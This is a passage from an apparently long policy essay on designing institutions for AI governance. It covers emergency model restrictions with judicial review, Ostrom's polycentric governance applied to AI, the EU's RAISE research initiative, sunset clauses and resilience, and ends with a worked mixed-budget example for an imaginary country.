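Courts could examine the classified part. The June order says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue merely because the government had ignored the order's own statement about licensing. This wording is standard and does not rule out claims under other laws. Rozenshtein considers the legal authority for the June letter plausible, so a challenge to it might well have failed. Litigation is also slow, and an 18-day shutdown could easily end before a judge ruled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach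 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, should include free speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

A time limit on emergency powers would help with that. If every restriction had expired after 14 days unless a court renewed it, officials would have had to justify the shutdown by June 26 or restore access four days earlier than they did. The Center for American Progress similarly suggests that Congress could give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

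Fixed terms would protect leaders from dismissal for refusing to punish a company, but would also protect an official whom a company had already won over. A board with staggered terms reduces both risks. With nine members and one vacancy a year, a president would normally appoint only four members in a four-year term, one short of a majority.

Governments should adopt these safeguards before they automate much of their own work. A judge who rules against a minister relies on officials to carry out the ruling. If an agency automates the work of 500 caseworkers and keeps only 20 supervisors, it has fewer people who might insist on obeying the ruling.

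## Dividing the work between central and local bodies

A country can use different arrangements for different decisions about AI. For example, it could test models nationally and let provinces choose their own tutoring software. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying public services and natural resources that several bodies ran at once. Her fieldwork is the best evidence that such arrangements can work, and it also shows fairly clearly when they don't.

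### Water, police and fisheries

Ostrom began with a groundwater basin on the Californian coast. Water companies, cities and oil companies were pumping out more than the rain replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Each had a reason to keep pumping, because using less only left more for its neighbours. No single authority ran the basin. The users met every month in a private association, where they could share information. They argued about who was to blame in court, which could make limits on pumping binding. They also asked the legislature and local voters for a special district that could raise money to replenish the basin.

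In the 1970s many reformers wanted to merge the small police departments around American cities. Ostrom and her colleagues compared large and small departments that served similar neighbourhoods, and found no case in which a large, centralised department did better across their measures. Departments in the 80 metropolitan areas they studied rarely duplicated one another's work. Areas tended to be more efficient when many departments provided direct services such as patrols, but only a few provided radio communication and crime laboratories.

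The best size therefore depended on the task, even within one service. The same may be true of AI tutoring. Teachers in each district can see whether pupils use the software, but few districts could afford specialists to test it for security flaws.

One of Ostrom's best-known cases is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers had quarrelled over the best spots. After a decade of experiments, they agreed to draw lots for starting places each September. Each boat then moves one place east every day until January, when it starts moving west, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots. A fisher who cheats will meet the person whose turn it is at that spot, so the rule needs almost no policing.

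Ostrom compared many such cases and found that lasting arrangements tended to share certain features. The table applies these features to two parts of AI policy.

| Feature | Four agencies sharing public chip time | A powerful AI model on sale worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | A register of users | Millions of users, some under false names |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Each agency can set its own | Usually one set of safeguards for everyone |
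| Users help to change the rules | Four agencies can meet | The company or its government decides |
| Monitors answer to the users | Agencies can read the machines' logs | Few outsiders can see what users do |
| Penalties start small | Fewer hours next month | No use after a catastrophe |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | A joint panel | Courts in several countries |
| Higher authorities respect the arrangement | Parliament can guarantee it | Other governments may ignore it |

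In large systems, Ostrom found these features at several levels, with small groups inside bigger ones. Communication also helped in laboratory experiments. People who could not talk to each other took too much from a shared resource, but once they could talk, they took less and earned more, even though nobody could enforce a promise.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Ostrom's principles to organisations where AI agents also make decisions. It treats the rules as ways of changing what each party gains by cooperating. Suppose a hospital gains the equivalent of $10,000 by booking chip hours it doesn't need, and half of such bookings show up in the logs. A penalty above $20,000 would make cheating unprofitable on average. The first penalty could be much smaller if the hospital expects to depend on the other agencies' goodwill for years.

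### Where the comparison with AI fails

The resource users Ostrom studied had time to learn. The lawsuit that limited pumping in one basin near Los Angeles lasted from 1945 to 1961. If a group took that long to agree on rules for an AI model, the model would be many generations out of date by then.

The basin also had many separate pumpers, whereas a few companies build the leading AI models. Ten provinces might buy ten tutoring products that all run on the same model. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, warning that seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses, so a failure could spread across whole industries. If ten independent products each have a 5 per cent chance of failing badly in a year, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If a fault in one shared model would make them all fail,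 that chance could be as high as 5 per cent.

Finally, when the fishers at Alanya broke their own rules, they mostly harmed each other. Someone who uses an AI model to design a virus harms people in countries that had no part in making the rules. Protection from an epidemic also differs from fish or chip time, because one person's safety does not use up another's and nobody can exclude a country that refuses to pay. Ostrom's results are therefore much better evidence for local control of tutoring than for leaving many separate bodies to prevent catastrophic misuse.

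### Shared evidence and common minimums

Mixed designs divide the four functions among different bodies: finding facts, choosing aims, allocating and enforcing. In one such design, local bodies share the same evidence but choose their own aims. For example, a national laboratory could test tutoring software and publish the results by age and language, and each province could then decide whether to prioritise reading or maths. The provinces would not each have to pay for the same tests, but a badly designed test would mislead all of them. A second, smaller team should therefore check the results by a different method.

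Shared evidence requires common definitions, and there are already too many to choose from. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a data set of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which ones to follow. A body that writes new rules can copy existing ones, which keeps things simple but entrenches them, or write different ones, which may improve on them but adds to the confusion. Faveri and colleagues favour deliberate overlap between separate sets of rules, for instance by having several countries write the same technical standard into their laws.

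Another design sets a common minimum and lets local bodies go further. The minimum should usually specify a result. If national law requires hospitals using diagnostic software to miss no more than 2 per cent of tumours, a hospital can comply by using any sufficiently accurate product or by having a doctor check every scan. If the law names an approved method, hospitals cannot switch to a better one until parliament changes the law.

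### A distributed institute or a "CERN for AI"

European scientists have argued since 2024 about how centralised an AI research institute should be. That April, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which would provide computing power, cloud services and training to researchers across Europe. A separate council would fund scientists in all disciplines who wanted to use AI. Others wanted a single "CERN for AI". In July, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a council to "pool all of our resources" as CERN does (quoted in Reddel and Pataki, 2024, *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*).

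Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024), three of the advisers, defended the distributed plan in *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*. They argued that AI would benefit every discipline, including the humanities, only if all universities had fair access to the machines. A central institute might also draw the best people away from universities and companies, and governments would then need other policies to compensate.

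The last piece of evidence cited against a single institute was Britain's Alan Turing Institute, where a review panel had called the centralised governance structure "a hindrance" because it did not represent the whole community. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since the panel's recommendations included a more diverse board, which a single institute could have from the start.

Holger Hoos, of a European confederation of AI laboratories, replied that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* adds that research on the most advanced models benefits from having chips and talented people in one place, as at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One site would also make it easier to protect dangerous research. The examples show that concentrated laboratories can succeed, but they leave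 out any that failed. Because the three organisations compete with one another, they are also better evidence for having large laboratories than for having only one.

The two sides partly had different projects in mind. Suppose 100 universities share 100 million chip hours equally. A million hours each may be plenty for studying proteins or transcribing an archive, but no university could train a model that needs 50 million. A single institute could train that model and still leave half the hours for everyone else. The advisers' plan is better for giving scientists access to AI, but a leading European model would be easier to build under their opponents' plan.

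The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a compromise in which a central hub would develop general-purpose models and separate teams across Europe would work on specific problems. Each team would have a deadline and milestones.

### The Resource for AI Science in Europe

On 3 November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which links existing institutions and has no new building. According to Science|Business' *The EU’s AI in science plan gets a mixed reception* (2025), its core was €107 million in calls for research proposals, about 0.1 per cent of the EU's research programme. The Commission also diverted €600 million from that programme to "gigafactories", huge clusters of AI chips for companies and scientists.

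Supporters of a single institute felt cheated. The Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* complains that officials borrowed CERN's name for something that barely resembles it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma* argues that the strategy tries to do too much, and that Europe should choose among helping academics get computing power, funding ambitious outside projects and building its own advanced AI laboratory. A policy director at the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure".

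RAISE also leaves most of the choice of research aims to the Commission. Its researchers work all over Europe, but the Commission provides the public money and decides which fields the funding calls cover, such as materials science and agriculture. In June 2026, the Commission invited academics to join a board that will advise on research priorities, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*.

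By late 2026 RAISE had made more progress in connecting people than in supplying them with chips. On 15 October it opened an online hub where researchers can look for data, computing power and expertise (EGI, *RAISE Hub*, 2026). Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French company Mistral and four other organisations pledged support, which can include computing capacity and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) adds that Mistral and CERN will develop what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics. But Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (2026) reports that the gigafactory plan had stalled by mid-November.

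Even if Europe gets the chips, someone will have to ration them, and a report from the Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, recommends an EU-wide system for doing so that balances public research, small businesses and start-ups. The dispute over a single institute could also reopen, since the Commission plans to develop RAISE further, including its governance and pooled resources, under the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

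### Review dates, sunset clauses and modular mandates

When RAISE began, some EU research projects were working from plans fixed before ChatGPT existed. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained that scientists had little freedom to change those plans. The EU's research commissioner wants to let scientists change course mid-project. A government can also plan for changes to the institutions themselves.

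A body with a review date must be examined by a certain day but continues if nobody acts, whereas a body with a sunset clause closes. Suppose a parliament creates 100 AI bodies, of which 60 turn out well and 40 badly. It votes on only 70 per cent of each group before the deadline, but always correctly. Review dates would then leave 12 bad bodies open, while sunset clauses would close 18 good ones. In this example, sunset clauses are better only if keeping a bad body does more than 1.5 times as much harm as losing a good one.

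That is likely for an emergency power to block AI models, but unlikely for an office that maintains a common file format for medical scans. Useful laws sometimes lapse by accident. In September 2025 the US Congress was deadlocked over the budget and let a law expire that protected companies for sharing information about cyberattacks, although both parties largely supported the law.

A modular mandate gives testing, funding and enforcement separate legal bases, so parliament can close a poor testing unit without interrupting grants. The Centre for Future Generations' proposed deadlines apply the same idea to research teams. However, people avoid long projects when their funding may end. A three-year clinical trial cannot depend on a two-year mandate, so a body that is closing should be able to transfer its existing commitments to another.

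### Reforming institutions and building resilience

End dates achieve little if parliament always renews a body unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues, who announced a research non-profit called STABL in November 2026, think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They reject the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. They also reject treating today's organisations and professions as fixed and making AI fit around them. Their examples of this are resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. In medicine, they would examine what stops researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation and which regulations to redesign. For an overloaded social court, the equivalent would be a better way to file claims.

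Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Training models to behave well and keeping them from dangerous users would then not be enough, so they want resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to become central to a broad set of defences. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for three days with paper records can survive a cyberattack, whichever model the attacker used. A ministry can pay for practice drills, but each hospital's staff have to carry them out.

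Resilience has been called the most neglected defence. That may be changing, because the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Pledged money must still be turned into practical protections, such as spare generators for hospitals.

The main objection is that thousands of local efforts may come too late. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring tremendous changes and that good governance and better alignment are urgent. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes governments as mostly "debating, drafting and waiting". If a country had 400 hospitals and enough specialists to prepare ten a month, 280 would still be unprepared after a year.

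Kapoor and colleagues reply in part that AI progresses much faster on tasks with easily checked results than on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. But this gives hospitals little reassurance, because breaking into a computer system is an easily checked task, and an attacker's software can detect at once whether it has succeeded.

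Resilience therefore seems a good defence against harms that people can contain and learn from, but a poor sole defence against harms that arrive quickly everywhere. Central programmes can be slow too; researchers may not receive much of the RAISE money until 2028 or 2029. The two approaches can help each other. In the example, delaying a dangerous model for 30 days would give the country time to prepare ten more hospitals, and a national team could send security updates to all 400 hospitals at once.

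Some groups are trying to work faster. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, spent 100 days studying AI-related cyber disruption with the people who run essential services. It was due to present its recommendations on 9 December 2026, according to its *100 Days Later* (2026), but the operators would still have to carry them out.

### A mixed design for the national budget

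The imaginary country could keep the amounts its central authority chose but divide the decisions differently. Parliament would set the amounts for one year, because some institution has to set them, and national bodies would make more of the decisions in areas where the effects spread further.

| Purpose | National decisions | Local decisions | Guard against lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, $100 million | Shared trials; a formula for dividing the money | Provinces choose software and hours | Review of the formula after three years |
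| Diagnosis, $250 million | Minimum accuracy; shared medical data | Hospitals choose products and staff | Data programme ends after four years unless renewed |
| Benefit processing, $300 million | A 20-day target; the right to a human decision | Local offices organise staff and software | Yearly review of the target |
| Defence against misuse, $250 million | Model tests; minimum rules; emergency suspensions | Hospitals and utilities prepare recovery plans | Suspensions lapse after 14 days unless a court renews them |

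Two separate national bodies would have to approve any model that could cause irreversible harm. The finance ministry would hold the remaining $100 million in reserve and release it under a rule agreed in advance, for example when benefit appeals exceed capacity by a fifth for two months running.

Suppose the security service finds a flaw in a diagnostic system that 40 hospitals use, and orders them to switch it off. The health service objects because the system catches 100 cancers early each month. The order takes effect at once, since an attacker could use the same flaw against all 40 hospitals. A judge, advised by a doctor and a security specialist, then has 14 days to renew the order or let it lapse. The judge might let hospitals use the system on computers with no network connection. If all 40 hospitals have to wait the full 14 days, about 47 patients will be diagnosed later, but requiring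 the security service to win its case first would leave the hospitals exposed to attack during that time.

The security service would be tempted to describe every flaw as a national emergency. If it had to compensate hospitals from its own budget for unjustified orders, it would probably be more careful, but it might also hesitate in a real emergency. A cap on the compensation would reduce the risk of hesitation.

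The mixed design would also cost more. Suppose each of the ten provinces spends $1 million on staff to choose tutoring software, while a national office could do the work for all of them for $2 million. The duplication costs $8 million. If the second approval body costs $5 million, the hearings $2 million and 30 liaison staff another $3 million, the total is $18 million, or 1.8 per cent of the budget. The extra spending is worthwhile if it makes the other $982 million about 2 per cent more effective, which seems achievable if even a few provinces avoid buying software their pupils won't use.

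Delay could do more harm. If the second approval held up a new diagnostic model for six weeks, and that model was as good as the first one, about 140 patients would be diagnosed later. The country could avoid most of these delays by requiring the second approval only for models that could help someone design a virus, and letting ordinary diagnostic software go ahead once it had passed its clinical trial.
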